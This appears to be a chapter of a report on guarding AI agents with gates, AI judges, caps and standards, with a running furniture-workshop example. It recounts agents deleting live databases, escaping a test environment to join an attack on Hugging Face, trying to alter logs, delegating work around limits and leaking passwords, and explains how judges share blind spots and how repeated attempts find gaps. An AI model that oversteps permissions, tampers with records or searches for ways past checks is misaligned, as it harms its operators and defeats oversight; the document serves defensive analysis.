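Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had used the same specification, did not think ambiguity had caused any of the shared faults they found. Shared faults would make programs fail together whatever their cause, but a clearer specification would prevent only those caused by ambiguity.

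### Why separate checkers miss the same cases

Two checkers can miss the same cases without copying each other, simply because some cases are harder than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from the research on multi-version software. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the probabilities that two checkers miss case x. Then

probability that both miss = average of m₁ × average of m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

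The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one checker also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two AI models check an agent's proposed actions. Nine in ten harmful actions are easy, and each model misses 3% of them. The remaining tenth are well disguised, and each model misses 73%. Each model then misses 10% overall, so multiplication predicts that they miss 1% together. They actually miss

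0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.73² = 0.054

or 5.4%, even though the models decide independently on every single action.

Ghanem argues that models trained on similar data probably share more of these difficult cases than people do. Buying models from different companies may not help much, because the companies train on much of the same public text and code. He cites earlier findings that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But he acknowledges that his central claim, that models which write, defend and attack software will fail together, is still a hypothesis. He expects conventional analysis programs and formal proofs to restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover.

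### Rules and AI judges in front of an agent

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such joint failures in gates for AI agents. The study is a single-author preprint, and Yang also helped build the rule layer and the test cases. It covers 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands that delete files or send out passwords, of which 560 should be blocked. The rule layer is a set of 174 text patterns that mark an action as suspicious. The AI judges are language models that read the action and give a verdict.

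| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted together | Missed together | Equivalent layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

Each judge missed 59 of the 560 actions. Of the 59 that one judge missed, the other judge also missed 29, or almost half. The rule layer missed seven of those 59, or 12%, which is about the share it missed overall. If these rates applied to the 20 harmful orders a year in the earlier workshop example, two judges together would let through about one order a year, and the rule layer together with one judge would let through one every four years.

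The last column uses a measure that Yang calls *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). The formula gives the number of fully independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For two layers that each miss 10%, a joint miss rate of 1% gives n = 2, and a joint miss rate of 5% gives n = 1.3. If both layers always miss the same actions, n = 1.

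The measure can be misleading when one layer is much weaker than the other. Suppose one layer misses 50% of harmful actions and the other misses 10%, all of which the weaker layer also misses. The weaker layer then adds nothing, but g is about 0.22 and n is 1.54. Yang therefore reports each result with the minimum value of n, which is its value when the weaker layer adds nothing. For the two pairs in the table, this minimum is 1.06 and 1.00.

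The two judges were both Anthropic models, but judges from different companies did little better. An OpenAI judge paired with a DeepSeek judge was worth just 1.26 layers when Yang counted only outright blocks as catches. By the same count, all four judges in the main test were together worth 1.65 layers.

These results support combining different kinds of safeguard, but they do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang set criteria for proving independence before collecting the new verdicts, and the data did not meet them. On another research team's test cases, where every layer missed most of the harmful actions, the result of combining rules and judges was only about halfway between what would be expected if their failures overlapped completely and if they were independent.

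### What another layer adds

A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor predictor of how much it adds to the others. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but a further layer caught. In total, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that the judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet caught nine that the judges had missed.

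A layer can be independent of the others and still be weak. The rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions in one collection of test cases, which involved cloud accounts, software supply chains and similar subjects that its rules did not cover. It missed about 6% in the other two collections. A layer that misses about half of harmful actions can at best halve the number that get past the judge. If an operator multiplied the 6% figure by the judge's miss rate to estimate how many harmful actions in the first collection would get past both layers, the estimate would be too low by a factor of almost nine.

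More layers also mean more false alarms, because any one layer can stop an action. The two judges in the table wrongly stopped 16 and 18 of 379 harmless actions. Together they would stop between 18 and 34 of them. The total is lower when their errors overlap, so the pair of judges that protects least may also cause the fewest false alarms.

The failure rate of a layer can change when its supplier updates it. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had responded. Another judge missed 95 harmful actions with a newer model and 21 with an older one, though the older model also wrongly stopped 76 harmless actions, compared with four for the newer model. Some of the difference may come from how Yang collected the answers. A firm that relies on an AI judge should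 record the model version for every verdict and repeat its tests when the version changes.

### When a judge passes the decision to a person

Besides allowing or blocking an action, a judge could ask for a human review. The judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. Whether these count as catches changed five of the study's results:

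| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions this judge missed | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Equivalent layers of pairs that include it | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions it caught after the other three judges failed | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules with a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

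The first method of counting assumes that the reviewer always stops a harmful action, and the second assumes that the reviewer never does. The actual miss rate depends on the reviewer, and the study did not include one. If a reviewer stopped half of the 47, the judge's effective miss rate would be about 5.6%. If the reviewer did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, it would be 8.7%. An operator therefore has to measure the reviewer's performance as another layer, and check whether the reviewer tends to miss the same actions as the judges.

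Nobody in the study tried to get around the gates. The 1.3% joint miss rate comes from a fixed set of actions, seven of which escaped both layers. An attacker who knows the rules could write every action to resemble those seven, and an agent that keeps rewording a refused action might find such a gap without an attacker's help. Yang warns that an operator facing an adaptive attacker cannot rely on the layers' measured independence.

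### Alignment methods that fail together

AI developers also train models to behave well, often by combining several methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether these methods fail independently. If ten methods each failed with probability 0.1 and their failures were independent, all ten would fail in one case in ten billion. If they always failed under the same conditions, all ten would fail in one case in ten, the same rate as a single method.

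Dung and Mai compare seven methods with seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current training. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. In the second, an AI model supplies the ratings. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The three share almost all their weaknesses. Each could fail if the model only pretends to have accepted its training, if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. One difference is that two AI models might conspire, which is not a danger when only people give the ratings.

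Other methods have different weaknesses. In *debate*, two AI models argue before a human judge, so one may expose the other's deception. *Representation engineering* finds and changes patterns inside a model linked to traits such as honesty. Dung and Mai think it could fail against a model that learned early on to deceive, but it does not depend on people being able to judge answers. The two methods would make up for most of each other's weaknesses if developers can make them work together. Both could still fail if training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way. So could every other method in the comparison except a proposed AI system that only explains and predicts and does not pursue goals.

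This evidence is much weaker than a count of joint failures. Dung and Mai judged each combination from theory and earlier studies, and call their analysis exploratory. They assessed whether a method could fail in a given condition, but not how likely the condition or the failure is. They also left out monitoring and other controls that act outside the model's training, though they consider these controls promising additional layers.

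Their argument implies that a less reliable method can be the better addition. Suppose a developer uses a method that fails in 10% of situations. If a second method fails in 5% of situations, all of them among that 10%, both methods fail together in 5% of situations. If the second method instead fails in 30% of situations, but independently of the first, both fail together in 3%.

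## How far the methods carry over to AI agents

A spending cap limits a loss whatever caused it, so the furniture workshop's owner does not need to know how her purchasing agent might go wrong. Because nobody can predict everything a language model will do, this protection against unforeseen errors is the best argument for applying the methods used in drug pumps, aircraft and chemical plants to AI agents.

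The argument has three premises:

1. Every route to the effect goes through the gate.
2. The agent cannot alter the gate.
3. The quantity that the gate caps is the one that does the harm.

A boiler's relief valve comes close to satisfying all of them. Pressure anywhere in the vessel reaches the valve, steam cannot tighten the valve's spring, and pressure is what bursts a boiler. For an AI agent, the owner can rely only on a weaker statement:

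total harm ≤ cap + harm by other routes + harm of other kinds

If the agent can alter the gate, it can set the cap in this formula to any value. The formal guarantee Bhattarai and Vu proved for gates has the same gaps.

### Routes around the gate

In July 2025, an AI programming agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which ruled out any change to live systems. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

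The freeze did not stop the agent because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still reach the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, suffered a similar deletion on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the programming tool Cursor, running a model from Anthropic, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the records of customers collecting cars. The agent had been working on a test version of the software when it had a problem with its login details. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the agent then used an access token meant for a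 limited function but carrying broad permissions.

Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It reports that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project, but its website did not make clear which kind to choose. Anyone who deleted a database through the website had 48 hours to undo it. That safeguard did not cover the programming interface the agent used, which deleted the database immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the interface too.

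The two accounts differ on the damage. Techzine reported that the deletion also erased the backups and that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. Railway says the backups only appeared to be missing and that it later recovered everything.

Amazon's cloud business had an outage in December 2025. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers let Amazon's programming agent Kiro make some changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment, causing a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says that only one service in one region was affected, that somebody had given a role the wrong permissions, and that any tool or person could have caused the same interruption.

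Amazon is right that the permissions were the part its engineers could fix, and it did fix them. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes the company as saying that a second person now has to review access to live systems. But excessive permissions matter more when an agent holds them. An employee may never use most of hers, because she knows that rebuilding an environment is a drastic way to fix a small fault. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about PocketOS, writing that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift.

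An agent can exceed its limits without using any credentials. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the originals. When the agent cleaned out the test folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 of the original files in less than two minutes. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is hard to check.

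Two more reports from 2026 fit the pattern, though both give little detail. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported in July that an agent had mistaken a live database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. The press covers such cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents delete data. They do show that a list of an agent's intended permissions can leave out the route by which it does damage.

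A well-meaning person can also open a new route around a restriction. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee whose AI assistant could not read the company's internal documentation through the official connection. He asked whether a different kind of access would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The company had restricted that one connection but not access to the documents themselves.

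The workshop's owner can look for such routes by starting from the effect, money leaving the firm, and listing the ways it could happen. Her list may include card payments through the gate, the bookkeeper's bank transfers, orders on account with a vendor, and a card number saved in the office browser. The gate covers only the first. She has to block the agent from using the other three or put them behind the gate, and repeat the exercise whenever the firm opens a new account.

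### Agents that interfere with the gate

In July 2026, agents undergoing an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems in two incidents on 19 July.

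Agents also tried to delete or alter records of their actions, according to both OpenAI's report on the attack and a report by METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate. In the independent investigation, one in five of the agents examined had expressed a clear interest in manipulating evidence. OpenAI says that the tampering did not affect the records its automated reviewers used, and that it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

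An AI agent might alter the logs used to monitor it in order to finish a task. Engineers at a chemical plant have to allow for a failed pressure sensor, but not for equipment that edits the pressure log to get a batch finished.

Other incidents in 2026 are weaker evidence of whether agents can defeat a gate, because the gate may not have been in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents during tests overseen by the Israeli security firm Irregular. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says that his firm had not set up the isolation as intended and that the models did not subvert it. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that Anthropic also attributed its incidents to failures of the test environment.

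If Lahav is right, those tests are cases of an open route, like the deleted databases. His explanation does not fit the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents got past controls that OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports a related behaviour at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. That rate is not a reliable estimate for the workshop's agent. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, and the company had removed some of the safeguards used in its public products. But a designer can no longer assume that an agent is unable to attack its own limits.

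In the workshop, the agent could influence the gate without hacking anything. Suppose the owner keeps the approved vendors on a second page of the stock spreadsheet, which the agent updates every day. An agent that needs veneer from an unlisted vendor could add the vendor's name, and the gate would then approve the order, as its rule requires. The gate has the same weakness wherever it relies on information the agent can edit.

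The agent also writes the reason that the office manager reads before she approves an order. It cannot approve the order itself, but it can describe a doubtful purchase as urgent. An AI model that checks the agent's actions can be misled in the same way. He and Yu (2026) warn in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that the proposal a checker must read may contain instructions to approve it. A program that only compares two numbers cannot be misled by such text.

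### Harm within every limit

Even if the owner has closed every other route and the agent cannot tamper with the gate, the agent can still do harm with orders that satisfy every rule. Each order in the table is placed with an approved vendor, ships to the workshop's address, has a new order number and stays within both spending limits.

| Order | Amount the gate records | Harm it does not count |
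|---|---:|---|
| Varnish, with a customer's whole email pasted into the order note to explain the hurry | $36 | The vendor now has the customer's address, phone number and complaint about a rival |
| A $570 dust extractor, bought as three separate modules | 3 × $190 | The manager never sees a purchase she would have rejected |
| Hinges, on terms that oblige the workshop to buy all its hinges from this vendor for two years | $150 | The workshop cannot switch to a cheaper vendor |

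An agent could do any of these things without malice. A customer's email is a good explanation of why an order is urgent. If the manager is on holiday and the gate is holding the order for the extractor, buying the modules separately lets the agent finish the job. The vendor with the exclusive terms may also have the lowest price.

The owner can add a rule for each case. If the gate adds up the week's orders from each vendor, it will hold the second module, but also ordinary repeat orders for screws. The gate already counts the most that the firm could owe under an order, but a promise to buy from nobody else has no stated price, so the owner could let the agent accept only terms that she has read beforehand. The order note has room for 500 characters, enough for the names and phone numbers of a dozen customers. She could replace the free text with a menu of eight delivery instructions, so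 that the agent can't include customer details in the note.

Each new rule deals with a kind of harm somebody has already thought of. Money is easy to cap because payments share a unit and the gate can add them up. Disclosures can't be added up this way, since one password may do more damage than a thousand delivery addresses. The owner can limit how many customer records the agent reads, but this limits the harm only roughly.

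Real assistants have leaked secrets during routine work. In another case that TechRadar describes, an engineer asked an AI assistant to review some software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a file for an access token it needed, but the file also held passwords for live systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company that sells protection against such leaks. A limit on the number of files or sessions would hardly have helped, because a single reading exposed the passwords.

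An outsider can also cause a leak of this kind. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A specially written email could make it expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

He and Yu give an invented example of an agent in a cloud system that has to repair a database connection. The agent concludes that a firewall is blocking the traffic and opens the database to the entire internet. It has permission to change the firewall and its request is correctly formatted, so a conventional rule that checks only those two things will allow the change. A rule forbidding public access to databases could prevent this, but someone would have to write it beforehand.

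### How small steps and delegation add up

A daily total can limit split purchases because prices add up. Other combinations of actions have no total to limit. Reading customer records may be harmless, and so may emailing vendors, but an agent that does both could send the records to a vendor. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists harm from such combinations among the ways agents differ from ordinary chatbots.

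The number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of actions. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different actions, and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered sequences of three. An owner who approves each action separately makes 20 decisions but hasn't assessed any of the sequences. She can't review thousands of them, but she can check whether the agent can both read private information and send text to outsiders, which would let it leak that information. Removing either ability prevents leaks by that route.

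An agent with long-term memory can store a false instruction and act on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for attacks spread over several sessions, so there is little evidence on how well any safeguard handles them. Chu classified the papers alone, and another reviewer's exact counts could differ.

Permissions can pile up in the same way. If the workshop's agent asks for one more permission each week and the owner grants each one because it seems reasonable for the task at hand, the agent has 52 new permissions after a year, and nobody has considered what it can do with all of them together. If every permission expired with its task, the agent would start each task without the permissions added for earlier ones.

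Delegation extends an agent's authority beyond its own permissions, as in Miller's example of Alice and Bob. Suppose the workshop has a second agent that schedules deliveries and can read customer records. If this agent answers whatever the purchasing agent asks, the purchasing agent can obtain those records too. Together, the agents can do anything either can do alone, and they can combine those actions.

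In the Hugging Face incident, one agent issued hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those posted while it was active, Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. The recipients often passed work on. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled, nine had received assignments that originated with this agent. A limit on what each agent may do by itself would not have limited what this agent could get done through others.

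A stricter rule for delegation is

permissions for a delegated task = requester's permissions ∩ helper's permissions

The symbol ∩ means that the helper may use only the permissions that both agents have. If the purchasing agent asks the scheduling agent about a customer, the scheduling agent has to refuse, because the purchasing agent is not allowed to read customer records. This keeps an agent from gaining authority by asking others. It also removes much of the reason for having specialised helpers, since a helper can no longer do anything for the requester that the requester could not do itself. The owner will want exceptions, such as letting the scheduling agent reveal a delivery date but nothing else about the customer.

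### Why a measured failure rate does not hold against a search

A relief valve that fails once in 100 demands has the same chance of failing whatever the operators hope for. High pressure cannot choose a moment when the valve is stuck or try a second valve after the first one opens, but an AI agent that meets a refusal may try something else.

Suppose a gate wrongly allows 1% of the harmful actions in a test. If an agent makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

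1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

An agent can make 100 attempts in an afternoon, while the column's shutdown system may face one demand in ten years. If several agents share what they learn, they can all repeat an attempt that worked for one of them.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can make the figures too low or too high. An agent that learns from each refusal will find a gap sooner than one that guesses. But if a strict spending check compares each order with the money left, and every payment goes through it, the five-hundredth attempt to overspend will fail just as the first did. A safeguard with a hard limit therefore holds up better against repeated attempts than one that recognises most bad actions, even if the second does very well in a test.

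An agent can look for a way around a limit without hostile intent. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress traces the incident to about 200 impossible test tasks. Instead of accepting failure, the agents went around the restrictions. The agent at PocketOS had a login problem and looked for another way in. When the assistant that NordLayer observed could not find its usual file, it collected all the settings stored on the computer, including more passwords. In each case an obstacle came first, so agents are most likely to test a limit when it stops them from finishing a task.

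A gate's designers usually test it on harmful actions that they or others have written as examples. An agent that cannot finish its task tries different actions, which tend to be the ones the gate misses. The failure rate therefore depends on the agent and the task as well as the gate, and a newer model may raise it even if the gate is unchanged. Adding more AI judges helps less than you would expect from their individual scores, because they tend to miss the same actions.

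Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that nobody can list all the failures of an AI agent in advance. They propose checks at three stages: whether the plan follows the user's instructions and the rules, whether the present situation is one in which the agent may act, and whether the action stays safe while it runs. All three have to hold, so the chances combine as

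P(safe) = P(plan) × P(situation, given plan) × P(action, given both)

If each of these conditional probabilities is 99%, the chance that all three checks succeed is about 97%, whether or not the checks are independent. If we know only how often each check succeeds overall, and that is also 99%, the chance that all three succeed is still at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97.

The weak point is the basis for the 99%. An agent's actions affect what it does next, so a thousand actions can't be treated as a thousand independent trials, and conditions change after deployment. Bensalem and colleagues list both as open problems, along with systems of several agents. Their position paper does not measure these probabilities for a working agent.

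### Narrower tasks and less access

Most solutions to these problems restrict what the agent can use. The agent then has fewer routes around the gate and can reach fewer parts of it, and the owner has fewer kinds of harm to anticipate.

| Restriction on the workshop's agent | What it prevents | What the workshop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It may order only items on a list of 60 | Unusual purchases and contracts | Staff have to buy anything new themselves |
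| It cannot read customer records | Leaks of customer data | It cannot match materials to a customer's order |
| It has its own login, which opens nothing but the stock list and the gate | Use of staff members' broader access | Somebody has to manage another account |
| It must stop and report after three refusals | A long search for a gap | Some orders wait although a harmless alternative exists |

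If a gate lets through 1% of harmful actions, an agent that makes three attempts has about a 3% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that makes a hundred has about a 63% chance. The owner should also tell the agent that it may report a task as impossible. This instruction can't block a harmful action, but it gives the agent less reason to look for a way around the gate.

Limits outside the agent's environment are harder for it to reach. An agent that took over every machine in the workshop could not raise the card issuer's cap unless it found the owner's login to the issuer's website. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack partly follows this approach. According to TechCentral.ie, the company said it would restrict internet access, isolate test environments more strictly, monitor the models' written reasoning more closely, and pause some activity when staff cannot quickly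 explain an alert.

Each restriction makes the agent less useful, which Qi and colleagues call the trade-off between trust and utility. If the agent saves the office manager ten hours a week and the restrictions in the table add four hours of work for her, the workshop still gains six. A firm that uses an agent to investigate unfamiliar problems would lose much more, because it cannot say in advance which files the agent will need. Even the laboratories face this trade-off. Lahav and the UK AI Security Institute both argue that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet.

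Extra checks can preserve some of the agent's freedom, but they add delay. He and Yu had a panel of different AI models vote on proposed changes to cloud systems. In their tests, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single checker, and added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. At four seconds each, 300 changes would take 20 minutes longer. He and Yu were evaluating their own system, and their safety figures leave out ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest to judge. The test scenarios were also fixed in advance, so the 0.3% figure does not apply to an agent that keeps searching for a way past the panel.

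### What US banks changed

By November 2026, several large and mid-sized American banks had tightened the limits on their own AI agents in response to the OpenAI incidents. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes the changes, citing unnamed people in banking and the wider industry. According to the report, no bank had yet suffered such an incident.

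The banks are separating agents from critical systems and restricting the agents' credentials to prevent them from bypassing controls. They keep test environments apart from the systems that run daily business. They are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials to act with permissions nobody gave it.

Passwords, activity records and security controls are increasingly kept out of agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. The records have to show which systems an agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved those actions.

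Some banks now limit how long an agent can run and how much work it can do. These limits reduce the damage from an agent that goes wrong, but they do not cap the harm from a single disclosure or a bad loan decision. Apart from closer monitoring after deployment, little in the report addresses harm that an agent does within its permissions.

The banks are also reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent from other systems. Such a switch has to identify any processes the agent has started, since these might otherwise keep running. Stopping an agent is safe only if somebody can take over its work, so banks are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

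Several of these details come from a single source, and Reuters does not say how many banks have made each change. Some of the controls already existed, and the banks only tested or extended them. The report is better evidence of what banks consider prudent than of how well they are protected.

### What carries over

The table lists the main mechanisms, the protection each can still give when the limited system is an AI agent, and the condition that protection depends on.

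| Mechanism | What carries over | Condition it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | A maximum loss in money, whatever the agent does | One ledger covers every payment and counts the most the firm could owe |
| Rate limit | Time to notice a fault | Somebody is watching, and each action has a maximum cost |
| Human approval | A chance to catch harm that no rule describes | Requests are few, and each shows facts that the agent did not supply |
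| Interlock or gate | A block on every action that its rules forbid | No other route leads to the effect, and the agent cannot change the rules or the facts |
| Fail-closed default | A crash or missing fact stops the action | The agent holds no credentials that work without the gate |
| Expiring credentials | Access ends without anyone having to act | The agent cannot renew them or find others |
| Kill switch | An end to further actions | It also stops helpers and processes that the agent started, and people can take over the work |
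| Delayed deletion and backups | Time to reverse damage to data | Every route to deletion has the delay, and the agent cannot reach the copies |
| Runtime monitor with a backup controller | Full protection for some machines and simple totals, little for most office work | Somebody can measure how close the harm is, and a tested backup action prevents it |
| Several layers | Less risk from ordinary mistakes | The layers differ in kind, and somebody has tested them together against an agent that searches for gaps |

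## Standards and law for AI inside safety limits

The furniture workshop's owner can decide for herself how much proof she needs that her gate works, but a company whose equipment could injure people may have to convince a regulator. In Britain, companies usually do this by following recognised standards, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 applies only to the process industry, as *AI at work* (2021) notes.

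### A specified function and evidence that it works

A *safety function* brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. For the distillation column, engineers might specify that both reboiler valves must close within two seconds if two of the three pressure sensors read above 8 bar. They also set a safety integrity level, which limits how often the function may fail.

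Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software developers apply more rigorous techniques as the required level rises, instead of relying on measured failure rates as hardware engineers do. For the column, a reviewer could trace the two-second requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

This doesn't work well for a neural network that has to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. Nobody can specify in pixels what a person looks like, so developers train the network on examples. A reviewer then finds millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "stop if someone is crouching". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) adds that a model may be wrong about important cases missing from its training data, and that further training on common cases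 can make it worse at rare but critical ones. A model that keeps learning in use also gradually diverges from the version that engineers tested.

According to IET, safety arguments traditionally prove that a system is deterministic and safe in everything it does. A trained network can also be deterministic, but showing that it is safe for every input is harder. IET concludes that developers need other kinds of safety argument, but there is no agreed good practice for these yet.

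Testing can supply some of the evidence. If a function fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that p, the probability of failure per test, is below 0.1, an engineer needs 29 successful tests in a row. To be equally confident that it is below 0.001, she needs about 3,000. The tests must also resemble the situations the robot will meet, because 3,000 tests in daylight would reveal little about how it performs on the night shift.

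### Three uses of AI

ISO/IEC's 2024 report, known as TR 5469, is a *technical report*, which informs engineers but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. The report covers three uses:

- **AI inside a safety function.** The network that stops the robot arm is an example.
- **A safety function without AI that protects AI-controlled equipment.** An AI system might adjust the column's heater while a conventional shutdown system stands by. The workshop's gate has the same structure, although it protects money.
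- **AI as a tool for designing a safety function.** A language model might write part of the shutdown program, which then runs without AI.

TR 5469 classifies each application by how the system uses AI and by the kind of AI technology. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises the scheme. The six usage levels run from A1, the highest, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, the lowest, where AI is outside the safety function and separated enough to have no effect on it. Engineers can use existing methods to develop and review class I technology, but these methods only partly cover class II and do not cover class III.

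Two German occupational safety experts criticised a draft of this scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They objected that the classes depend on compliance with functional safety standards, not on the features of the technology, although the report exists because those standards fail to address AI. They also said the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so an AI system that stops a small conveyor belt could have the same level as one that stops a metal press.

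### A backup without AI

Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe three ways in which the draft report proposed to make a system with machine learning safer:

- A conventional backup takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup may simply do nothing, if doing nothing is safe.
- A supervisor keeps the model's actions within a safe range.
- Several models run side by side, and the system combines or votes on their outputs.

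The first resembles the Simplex architecture, and the second the safety filter on the F-16. Egawa and Mariani present voting as the option when neither a backup nor safe limits are available. They recommend that the voting models differ in their development teams, training data and labelling rules, among other things. These differences may not prevent all shared errors, because in the experiments with separately written programs, different teams still made some of the same mistakes.

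Flehmig and colleagues kept AI outside the safety function in their design for fuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air. Because a shutdown is costly, two AI models estimate the size of a leak and forecast where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before a shutdown becomes necessary. The models take seconds, whereas a detailed physical simulation takes hours. If the forecast is wrong, the shutdown still works. The researchers tested the models on data from an open-ended channel because they knew of no publicly available data from a ship's tank room, so the models' accuracy on board is unknown.

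In this design, the AI system and the shutdown use the same sensors. A sensor that reads too low could distort the forecast and delay the shutdown, so an analyst could not count an operator who relies on the forecast as an independent layer against that fault. If the company claimed risk reduction for this operator, it would also struggle to argue that the AI system played no part in a safety function.

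### The next standards

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes the requirements part. That part covers the same three uses as TR 5469, adds the use of AI to verify safety functions, and is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards.

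Companies cannot yet rely on TS 22440, which Flehmig and colleagues described in October 2026 as a committee draft. Comments on the part containing examples had closed on 10 April, according to its ISO/IEC project record, *Artificial Intelligence*. Even when finished, TS 22440 will be a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will replace the 2010 edition, and IEC lists a clarification about AI among its significant changes. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, part 1 of the draft applies to class I software, and to class II if engineers also follow the additional requirements in TS 22440. For class III, the draft states only that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A company could therefore show that a computer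 seldom breaks down without showing that the neural network on it recognises people. The BSI text of part 3, on software, also mentions class III but does not make clear what engineers should do about it.

The draft also requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, though it leaves the precautions to security standards. This requirement may have been written with human attackers in mind, but a company whose AI agents can reach its safety equipment has good reason to include the agents in the analysis.

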